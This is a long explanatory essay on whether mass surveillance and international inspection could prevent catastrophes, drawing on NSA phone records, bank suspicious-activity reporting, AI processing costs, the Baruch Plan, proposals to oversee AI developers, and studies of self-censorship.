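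False alarms are easier to measure because there are plenty of innocent people to test the system on. But the operators could not always tell whether an alarm was false. A man arrested early with a few chemicals and an angry diary might have been weeks from an attack or might never have carried one out, and the operators could have found out only by waiting, at the risk of an attack.

Banks already search for something about as rare as one in a million, though under much easier conditions, because they know the names they are looking for. They check their customers and wire transfers against the US Treasury's published lists of people and firms under sanctions. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 US banks by their own industry group, found that the median share of true matches was 0.00004 per cent, or one in 2.5 million. Some banks found no true customer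 matches. The 19 banks employed more than 915 people and spent roughly $173 million on this and related sanctions work.

### The phone records of a whole country

Outsiders have examined one real programme of mass surveillance in unusual detail. From late 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected telephone records in bulk, at first on the president's authority and from 2006 under orders from a secret court. The records showed the date, time and length of each call and the numbers involved, but not what anyone said. They covered most Americans, and the agency kept them for five years. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the press. Seven months later the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan government agency whose members saw classified files, published its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted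 under Section 215* (2014).

NSA analysts started each search from a number that one of 22 designated officials had reason to link to terrorism, rather than scanning the whole database for suspicious patterns. They could then retrieve that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts one step beyond. If every phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would return about a million numbers. The searches were meant to find links that investigators would miss if they requested one customer's records at a time. Suppose suspect A calls B, who seems unremarkable, and B calls C, who already interests the agency. The database shows the connection between A and C at once, whereas an investigator might never have requested B's records.

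After the leak, the intelligence agencies listed 54 cases in which this or another programme had contributed to a success. The Oversight Board studied the twelve that involved the phone records and sorted them by how the records had helped, counting some cases more than once.

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no apparent US link | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
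| Supplied leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Contributed directly to disrupting a plot | 0 |

The unknown suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist organisation but was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

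The most widely discussed case was a plot to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan and intercepted urgent emails asking him how to mix explosives. The FBI traced them to Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him as he drove to New York. According to the Oversight Board, the bulk phone records played no part in stopping the attack, though they later corroborated information about an accomplice investigators already knew about. Zazi had exposed himself by writing to someone the NSA was already watching, which a plotter working alone from a published recipe would not need to do.

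The board warned against judging an intelligence tool only by whether it supplies the decisive clue, since analysts combine many sources. There may also have been few plots for the records to reveal. The board found that when investigators already had a suspect, holding nearly everyone's records added little to what they could get through targeted requests. Because every search began with an existing suspect, the programme never tested whether software can pick unknown plotters out of a whole population.

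### Millions of reports about customers

Banks do screen whole populations. US law requires them and other financial businesses to send the government a suspicious activity report when a customer's transactions look wrong. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) puts the annual total at 4.1 million, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 2.19 million. Commentators often say that banks file about 4 million a year, but they are including reports from other businesses.

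The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a higher total of 4.8 million. The two figures cover slightly different periods, and some of the gap may come from continuing and amended reports, which Thomson Reuters estimates add about 20 per cent to the official count.

Few bank alerts are known to lead to an inquiry from law enforcement. In 2017 the 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of those reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, which implies very roughly one inquiry for every 600 alerts. The banks employed 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion to comply with the reporting rules as a whole. They have an interest in making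 the rules look wasteful, and their figures miss some uses of the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

Terrorism accounts for a tiny share of these reports. In FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), about 1,500 of the year's 4.6 million reports were labeled as terrorist financing, or one in 3,000. In fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN, 636 reports, or about one in 7,500, named 279 people whom the FBI was investigating for international terrorism but who had not been convicted of it.

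FinCEN justifies the system mainly by how often investigators use it. Investigators ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. Of the cases that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators opened that year, 88.6 per cent had a main subject who appeared in at least one filing, but only 11.7 per cent began with a filing. Here too the records mostly help investigators learn more about people they have already noticed.

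In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses that small share to argue for abolishing the system. The title compares an estimated 275 IRS investigations with every kind of filing, including more than 21 million routine reports of large cash transactions. By his own inputs, however, those 275 investigations began with suspicious activity reports, and all filings together started about 308. Counting only suspicious activity reports, the rate is about one investigation for every 17,500 reports. Other agencies also use the reports, and FinCEN doesn't say how many FBI cases began with one.

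Law enforcement agencies use an even smaller share of the cash reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, counted roughly 167 million of them over ten years. The agencies had looked at about 5.4 per cent through FinCEN's portal, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

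The roughly 300 investigations a year do show that screening millions of customers can uncover offenders whom nobody had suspected. But tax evasion, fraud and money laundering are common crimes. If the same screening were used to find one plotter in a million people, far fewer of its alerts would be real cases, and it would have far fewer past cases to learn from.

### The price per person

At Bostrom's estimate of $140 a year each, monitoring 8 billion people would cost $1.12 trillion. He puts the cost at less than 1 per cent of world output, but does not say which measure of output he used. In 2019, when he published, the share was nearly 1.3 per cent at market exchange rates (output of about $88 trillion) and about 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By 2025 growth and inflation had raised output at market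 rates to around $117 trillion, so the claim now holds on both measures, though only just at market rates.

Market exchange rates are better for pricing cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing power parity is better for the wages of local police. A world average also hides differences in what countries can afford. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, $140 per person is 14 per cent of output, so richer countries would have to cover most of the bill. Still, Bostrom thinks that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall by reducing ordinary crime and what it costs in police, courts and prisons.

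The $140 was a hypothetical price that he expected technology to reach. In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost at existing AI prices in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He assumed that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras and that an AI model examines one frame from each every ten seconds. Developers charge for AI by the token, a small chunk of text or image data. Patel allowed 1,000 tokens per frame at 10 cents per million tokens, which was already the price of good freely available models. Processing one camera's frames for a year, about 3.15 million of them, would take 3.15 billion tokens and cost $315. The total for all 100 million cameras is about $30 billion a year.

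That covers only the processing, not the cameras, the connections, the storage or the people needed to respond. A frame every ten seconds may show that a man is at a workbench but will often miss what his hands are doing. Processing a freedom tag's video at the same rate would cost $315 a year per person, more than twice Bostrom's figure, even without the cost of the tag itself. Processing one frame a second would cost ten times as much.

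But AI prices are falling quickly. Patel assumed that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, which would cut his $30 billion to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. At that rate, the processing cost for a once-every-ten-seconds tag would drop below $140 a year in a little over four months, and for a once-a-second tag in a little over sixteen months.

### What cheap AI solves and what it leaves

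Cheap AI has removed the old objection that nobody could watch all the screens. If one guard could follow ten cameras, the 100 million in Patel's example would need 10 million guards on duty around the clock, or about 42 million people working 40-hour weeks. Patel argues that lack of manpower has been the main practical limit on a government that can already buy or demand vast amounts of data about its citizens. The same limit applies to paperwork. The Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* describes FinCEN as reading almost none of the suspicious activity reports it receives. At Patel's price and 2,000 tokens a report, a model could read all 4.8 million for less than $1,000.

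Accuracy improves too, though by less. A model can go through a suspect's whole history before it raises an alarm, which no guard has time to do, and that should clear many innocent people. But a second run of the same model is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, so it isn't an independent check. Cheap reading can also produce more alerts than it resolves. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents at financial firms to sharply increase the number of suspicious activity reports and warns that they may add more noise than useful intelligence. A cheaper model also doesn't solve the problem of the missing 24,000 test plotters.

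Coverage depends on working equipment and on governments taking part. If 0.1 per cent of tags were broken or out of range at any moment, 8 million people would be unwatched. Even if the failures were random, on average eight of those people would be plotters, as many as a system with a 99.9 per cent success rate would miss in total. The failures would soon stop being random if plotters could break their own tags and had a few hours to act before anyone came to replace the tags. Countries that refused to join would leave far larger gaps.

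People also change their behaviour to avoid detection. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Banks now look for that as well, and in fiscal 2023 FinCEN received about 1.3 million reports that mentioned it. But structuring is a poor clue. It accounted for 18 per cent of alerts at the banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey that sorted alerts by type, and only 3,545 of their structuring reports led to follow-up inquiries. AI could also help people evade surveillance. Patel expects governments to be able to run surveillance on freely available models, and a plotter could download the same model and adjust their behaviour until the model no longer flagged it.

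The hardest problem for surveillance is that nobody knows what the dangerous act will be. If it depends on a technology that doesn't exist yet, the operators can't know how long the preparations would take or what they would look like. Ćirković's proposed map of future technologies would answer some of these questions if anyone could draw it. Cheap AI does help once the danger is known. Older image-recognition software needed many labelled examples, but current general models can follow a written description, so the operators could start looking for a new weapon within hours of learning how it worked.

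The people watching would be looking for ordinary things. Someone repairing a torch might have glass, metal and a battery on the table, the same materials as in the easy nukes example. Only their exact arrangement separates a bomb from a torch, so the software and the officers who check its alarms would need a precise description of that arrangement. On Bostrom's estimate, a million officers would include, on average, at least one person who would want to use the description to build a bomb.

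## Why states and powerful companies are the hardest to watch

Mass surveillance has to find a few thousand dangerous people among eight billion. Dangerous governments and large companies are easy to find, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and only a handful of companies train the most capable AI systems. An international agency could afford hundreds of inspectors for each, but it would have trouble getting them access and acting on what they found.

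These few actors also hold most of the destructive power that already exists. A system that monitored every ordinary citizen but exempted presidents and weapons laboratories would do nothing to prevent Bostrom's safe first strike. Making a president wear a freedom tag would not help much either. Presidents sign orders and sit in meetings rather than assemble weapons, and the software would need a great deal of classified background to tell a dangerous order from a routine one.

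### Exemptions, secrets and force

A government would usually decide who has to wear the tag. Even an honest government has reasons to exempt its own spies and weapons designers, since recordings of their work would be valuable to any enemy. Similar exemptions already exist between states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that this kind of monitoring applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive.

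Some secrets lose their value once an inspector has seen them. A list of a state's cyber weapons, for example, would let its rivals fix the flaws those weapons exploit, whereas an inspector can count artillery shells without making them less dangerous.

The earlier arms race example, in which each state's payoff from racing is −5, shows how secrets can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would also expose secrets worth *s* to each state. An inspected agreement then gives each a payoff of −*s*, so both prefer it to the race only if *s* is less than 5. If *s* is 6, both will race, although both would do better if they could trust each other. Lighter inspections would lower *s*, but also the chance of catching a cheat. A state that expects to win the race is even harder to persuade, because no inspected agreement can match the gain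 of 10 that it hopes for.

Enforcement is the next obstacle. Police can raid a chemist's lab, but nobody can use force against a nuclear-armed state without risking war. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the other powers must be able to detect and disrupt a violation before it changes the balance of power. If a forbidden weapon takes twelve months to build and inspectors notice it after nine, the others have three months to agree on a response and carry it out.

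Companies have no armies, and even countries with no leading AI firms can fine a multinational billions of dollars. But *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, describes government lawyers as hopelessly outgunned when they try to apply existing laws to technology companies. A company is easier to inspect than a state if its own government wants the inspection. The government may not want it, because a rule that holds back its leading companies could weaken the country against its rivals.

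Bostrom's remedy for states' failure to coordinate on security is stronger global governance. But setting up a worldwide inspection system also requires coordination, among the same powers whose failure to agree made it necessary. They could still agree to it. Two traders who distrust each other may agree on someone to hold the money, and two states might accept one inspectorate more easily than they could settle each dispute separately. It is an open question whether great powers would ever accept inspection of a weapon they thought decisive.

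### A plan to own the world's uranium

They came nearest in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the attempt from the first proposals to its collapse. Stalin had agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly authorised it the next month. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee to work out an American position, under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The committee turned to consultants headed by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the wartime bomb project.

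Oppenheimer's group decided that inspection alone would fail. If states ran their own uranium mines and fuel plants and merely promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to judge the purpose of everything they saw. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which the committee completed in March 1946, found "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection and similar police methods.

Its alternative was a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own and run all mining, refining and production of the materials that could fuel a bomb. The authority would also have its own reactors and large laboratories, which would study both military and peaceful uses of atomic energy. States could run power stations and civilian research under licence and inspection, using fuel the authority supplied. This would make inspection much simpler, because a government that opened a uranium mine would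 be breaking the rules whatever it planned to do with the uranium.

The planners also wanted the authority's plants spread among several countries, so that if the authority collapsed and governments seized the plants in their own territory, no single government would get them all.

Part of the plan depended on the authority "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope that would make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon called this impractical, and it has never worked as the planners hoped. The report also left open whether the existing American bombs would be destroyed or pass to the UN, probably on purpose, because each option had powerful opponents. The United States would hand over its facilities and knowledge in stages, with the bombs last, and the report set no date for it to stop making new ones.

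### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American proposal. In his opening speech on 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). By then he had changed the plan, partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He left mining and refining to private industry, removed the veto on atomic matters and called for swift punishment of violators, possibly by atomic attack. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the earlier report had relied on transparency and cooperation between the two powers for enforcement.

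Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that began with disarmament instead. Every country would renounce atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy those it had. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would make sure states kept the agreement, both under the Security Council.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
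|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | A UN authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them, under UN licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Given up at the last stage | Given up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | Cooperation, not immediate punishment | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Each state sets penalties in its own law |
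| Security Council veto | No change proposed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which lets any permanent member of the Security Council block a decision. He wanted to remove it for punishments under the treaty, because otherwise the Soviet Union could break the treaty and then veto its own punishment. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann both thought this change hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, they argued, the real decision for the others would be whether to go to war, and they could make it without a UN vote. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which may have made it hard for him to back down.

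The order of the steps caused a more serious dispute. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources first, while the United States kept its bombs and went on making them. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that it would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. The survey could also have given American bombers a list of targets. Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided in the Soviet Union's favor, because the United States would have disarmed at once with little assurance that Soviet scientists had stopped work.

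In December 1946, ten members voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as an effective veto.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself after August 1945 to building a bomb, and he opposed any foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. The two countries were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spies in the atomic programme turned American opinion against sharing anything.

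Many American officials saw little need for a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. Few people could challenge Groves, because he controlled the secret information behind his estimate. He believed that the United States and its allies could corner the world's high-grade uranium, but he kept the effort to do so secret even from people who were using his forecast to make policy.

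Secrecy also misled American officials about their own arsenal. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs the country had. A full exchange of information would have shown Moscow how small the arsenal behind the American monopoly was.

Historians disagree about how sincere either side was. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* describes an "early, serious attempt" at international control, while Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of 1946 the US administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Each description fits some of the people involved, since Oppenheimer's group seems to have believed in its plan, while Baruch gave up on a deal as soon as the talks stalled. Historians know much less about Soviet thinking. Zaidi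 and Dafoe doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have saved the plan, and they name only large changes that might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides.

The offer of an inspectorate did not remove the distrust between the two governments. They argued instead over who would be inspected first and who would control the inspectors. This is only one case, from the start of the Cold War, and it cannot prove that great powers will always refuse.

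### Steps, shocks and ultimatums

One way out of the circle is to take small steps, each building enough trust for the next. Vannevar Bush, the US government's senior science administrator, proposed this in November 1945. Countries would first share basic science, then begin inspections and gradually exchange more sensitive information. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful use only after that. But each step helps one side more than the other, because a state with bombs and a state with secret laboratories have nothing equal to exchange.

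Starting early would help, because a state that doesn't know whether it will lead or trail has more reason to accept limits on everyone. But at that point nobody understands the danger well, so the rules may cover the wrong thing. Going slowly is also risky, because arsenals can grow quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

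States may also take only the easy steps. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers accepting verified limits on the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Major powers did ban biological weapons, but they had nuclear weapons as a better deterrent. The ban included no means of checking compliance, and the Soviet Union flagrantly broke it. The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to limit deployed nuclear warheads, when an additional warhead was worth little to either. Great powers can therefore reach agreements gradually, but their record of doing so is weakest for the weapons they want most.

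A disaster might push governments further. Zaidi and Dafoe credit the shock of the Second World War and Hiroshima with turning proposals that would normally have looked naive into official policy. But Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946, and a year later Oppenheimer himself was urging the United States to withdraw from the talks. Shocks can also speed up a race. Stalin accelerated his bomb programme after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet test spurred the Americans to build the hydrogen bomb. Secrecy had delayed serious work on international control until after the bombs fell, so having a plan ready might make better use of such a moment, but waiting for a shock would still mean suffering the disaster first.

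The remaining option was force, which several generals and writers wanted to use while the United States had its nuclear monopoly. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have American bombers attack its atomic sites. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had pacifist sympathies, called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace.

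Zaidi and Dafoe estimate very roughly that such a war would have killed millions of Soviet people and at least hundreds of thousands among America's allies, and that Soviet troops would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for a year or more. They admit they have no clear source for the death figures. The war might also have failed. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners had immense difficulty choosing targets because they knew little about where the Soviet sites were. They needed the information that inspection was supposed to provide before they could impose inspection by force. If the war had succeeded, the United States would have become the only power that nobody could inspect.

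### The case for an international monopoly

Oppenheimer's idea of owning the dangerous work has returned in the debate about AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that an international monopoly on the most advanced AI would need less invasive monitoring than an agreement that leaves the technology with states and companies but forbids certain uses. Under such an agreement, governments and companies keep their data centres, and inspectors have to check whether each large training run is building a forbidden system. That takes them close to military and commercial secrets. Under a monopoly, only one international body is allowed to have the necessary computing power, so inspectors need to know where the advanced chips are and can mostly ignore how people use other chips.

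The supply chain for AI chips makes this more plausible than it sounds. A single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Training the best systems is also extremely expensive, so a well-funded international project might get so far ahead that rivals would give up without anyone threatening them.

States would give up sovereignty by handing the body a technology on which their armies and much of their economies might come to depend. The body could seize power, or a few states could capture it and shut out the rest. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect poorer countries in particular to hesitate before trusting it. They suggest technical locks that would let a training run start only if several major powers each supplied a key. They also suggest putting the computers where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons, though this would reassure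 the United States and China more than it would reassure a country without long-range missiles.

Watching chips may also become less effective. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train an image-recognition model every six months. If AI overall followed that pace, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in five years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites. The monopoly could still stay ahead by using the same improvements on its larger stock of chips. But its lead would offer little protection if a modest system could help someone make a biological weapon. In that case, Emery-Xu and colleagues think some form of global verification would be necessary after all.

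A monopoly does not escape the circle either, since the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed one and the powers did not accept it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that AI could be different because, unlike nuclear technology, it may concentrate in few hands by itself. A natural leader might emerge, but it would then have to give its lead to an international body, as the United States would have had to do in 1946. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay on the Baruch Plan and AI, draws the opposite lesson, that a single monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is too soon to tell which approach could work.

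### What outsiders can see inside AI companies

For now, companies build the most capable AI systems and often use them internally before anyone else can. Governments have only incomplete information about these unreleased models. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, notes that in 2025 the United States revoked an order requiring developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of compute. China's 2023 rules exempted unreleased systems, though an earlier draft had covered them. The European Union presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, but its code of practice lets each company define its own risk levels.

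A company that defines its own limits can also change them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a threshold for chemical and biological weapons that covered any model able to "significantly help" certain groups make them. In April 2026 it acknowledged that a new model met this wording if read very literally, but said the model did not pose the level of risk the wording was meant to capture. In May it rewrote the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the new version covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and the company says its models fall short of that. The old wording may well have been too loose, but the same company wrote the rule, decided that its model did not really break it, and then replaced it.

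Anthropic has also given outsiders an unusually close look at its work. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked at the company from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with around fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

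Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

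Anthropic's reason is hard to dismiss, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could accelerate the race. But this reason applies most strongly to the most alarming evidence. If a company found a way to make its models improve ten times as fast, the public would badly need to know, but competitors would also be eager for the details.

An evaluator bound by confidentiality is one compromise. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of secrecy (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026), but it can still disagree with a company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This was real scrutiny, but it depended on Anthropic's consent, and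 outsiders have to take METR's word for much of it.

A committee of the British House of Commons, through its chair, Liam Byrne, asked for METR's full report in November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to refuse to share it in confidence with a parliamentary committee, and asked for the unredacted report by 11 December.

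## What constant observation does to people and societies

Suppose the High-tech Panopticon works as intended. Every government takes part, officers rarely accuse an innocent person, and nobody uses the recordings for private ends. A woman wearing a tag tells her sister that her marriage is failing. The software finds nothing suspicious, and no officer ever sees the recording. Critics of surveillance would still say the system has harmed her, but they explain the harm differently.

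### Privacy and unchecked power

Some hold that privacy has value in itself. The philosopher Stanley Benn argued in *Privacy, Freedom, and Respect for Persons* (1971) that watching someone can wrong him even if it never harms him. A hidden observer deceives him about his situation, since he acts believing he is alone, and an open observer forces him to see himself through someone else's eyes. The woman with the tag meant to speak to one listener, and the system added another without her agreement. On this view, a fall in crime might outweigh the loss of privacy, but the loss would remain. It is hard to say how much this loss matters, since many people give up privacy for small conveniences and don't seem to miss it.

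Another objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if he never does. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats him, but the slave has to stay in his favour. Officials who hold the woman's recording have a similar power over her. On the republican account, she is less free because they could embarrass her with it, or hint that they might, even if they never do.

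Republicans accept police and courts if the law limits their powers and citizens can challenge their decisions. They object to unchecked surveillance, so good enough checks would satisfy them, but they would not satisfy Benn. Whether those checks would survive if a tyrant seized the system is a separate problem.

### Why harmless acts are easy to deter

One objection to constant surveillance is that people censor themselves when they expect to be watched, even if what they want to do is legal. Researchers can test this objection more directly than the others. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes Germany's constitutional court, which reasoned that people who don't know whether anyone is recording their unusual behaviour will try not to attract attention with it. The American legal scholar Neil Richards argues that the right to free speech should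 therefore also protect "intellectual privacy", the freedom to read and form opinions unobserved.

The threshold from the theory of inspections, p ≥ G/(G + L), helps explain such caution. Suppose that reading an article is worth 10 cents to someone, and that falling under suspicion for it would cost her $100,000 in legal fees and lost work. She will stay away if she thinks the chance of suspicion is as low as one in a million, while a plotter whom no penalty would deter will still read it. Surveillance therefore deters mildly useful lawful acts far more easily than serious crimes, where the gain is large.

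### Wikipedia after Snowden

Snowden's leaks in June 2013 also revealed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA collected internet communications. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) used the publicity around the leaks to test whether people had begun to avoid reading about sensitive topics. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney recalls realising that he did not need to design a laboratory experiment, because everyone was already living in one.

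He counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose them using the terrorism section of a keyword list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles included "Dirty bomb" and "Car bomb", but also "Pakistan" and "Nationalism". He fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them. His main results leave out the article on Hamas, whose readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza.

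| Articles | Immediate change in views, June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism-related topics | −24% | Yes |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive of these | −26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | −19% | Yes, but not after a correction |
| 34 on infrastructure | −2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 per cent of its views, so Penney attributes only about 10 or 11 points of the fall to the sensitive topics. Even this estimate is uncertain. In the text he describes the 19 per cent fall for the security articles as statistically insignificant, but in his table he marks it as significant. It loses significance only when he corrects for the similarity between neighbouring months.

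Penney also found that the 47 articles went from gaining about 41,000 views a month before the leaks to losing about 26,000 a month afterwards, which he takes as a sign of a lasting effect. However, The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that he counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole cover all devices, so they cannot rule out the move to phones as the explanation. The smaller comparison groups are a better guide, and none of them shows a significant change of trend. A fall of about a tenth in June 2013 is plausible, but the evidence for a permanent fall is weaker.

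Few readers probably expected to go to prison. Penney asked 415 internet users to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they thought reading about the topics was to get them into trouble, and how likely they would be to avoid the topics if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. The average ratings were 1.95 for getting into trouble and 2.62 for avoiding the topics. Penney thinks that people feared being labelled deviant or suffering some vaguer harm.

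### Experiments with reminders

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after the government crushed mass protests and hundreds of people died. Karpa reminded a randomly chosen group that the government could gain access to information about their online activity. He then asked respondents whether it was justified to protest for political change, to help Russia avoid sanctions, and for Russia to invade Ukraine. The reminder raised the share who preferred not to answer by 3.3 percentage points, from about 31 per cent, and most of the effect came from the question about protest. The increase was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among the rest. Assuring another group that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference.

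Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, found small effects in a democracy too. They sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles on sensitive topics over six weeks, choosing at random each time whether the article dealt with data collection. For example, one version of an article reported new abortion bans in US states, while the other described women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans. After people read about data collection, their comfort with sharing an opinion online was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale, and their odds of feeling comfortable searching for information were 13 per cent lower.

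But participants who happened to receive more of the data-collection articles were clearly more reticent only about searching, not overall. Either the effect fades quickly or the number of articles varied too little between participants to show a difference. The Swiss participants also felt watched from the start, scoring around 3.7 out of 5, and the articles raised that score by only 0.04. Both experiments therefore compare people who have just thought about surveillance with people who haven't, and neither includes anyone who lives without surveillance.

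Other studies have found little or no effect. One, listed by Festic and colleagues, examined more than seven million Facebook comments around the introduction of a German law against online hate speech. Slightly more comments disappeared, but the researchers saw no other sign of self-censorship. People who approve of surveillance may still censor themselves. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports a study by Elizabeth Stoycheff in which even people who believed they held the majority opinion were less likely to comment if they thought government monitoring was necessary.

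The effect on published work can be easier to see when an author's funding is at risk. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) studied what economists wrote after a list of words flagged by the US government became public in early 2025. Economists at universities more dependent on federal money reduced their content on gender, race and the environment that contained flagged words, relative to other American and British economists. Self-censorship seemed to explain this better than cancelled grants did. Political pressure caused the change, rather than a surveillance system, but an automated monitor could easily search for the same words.

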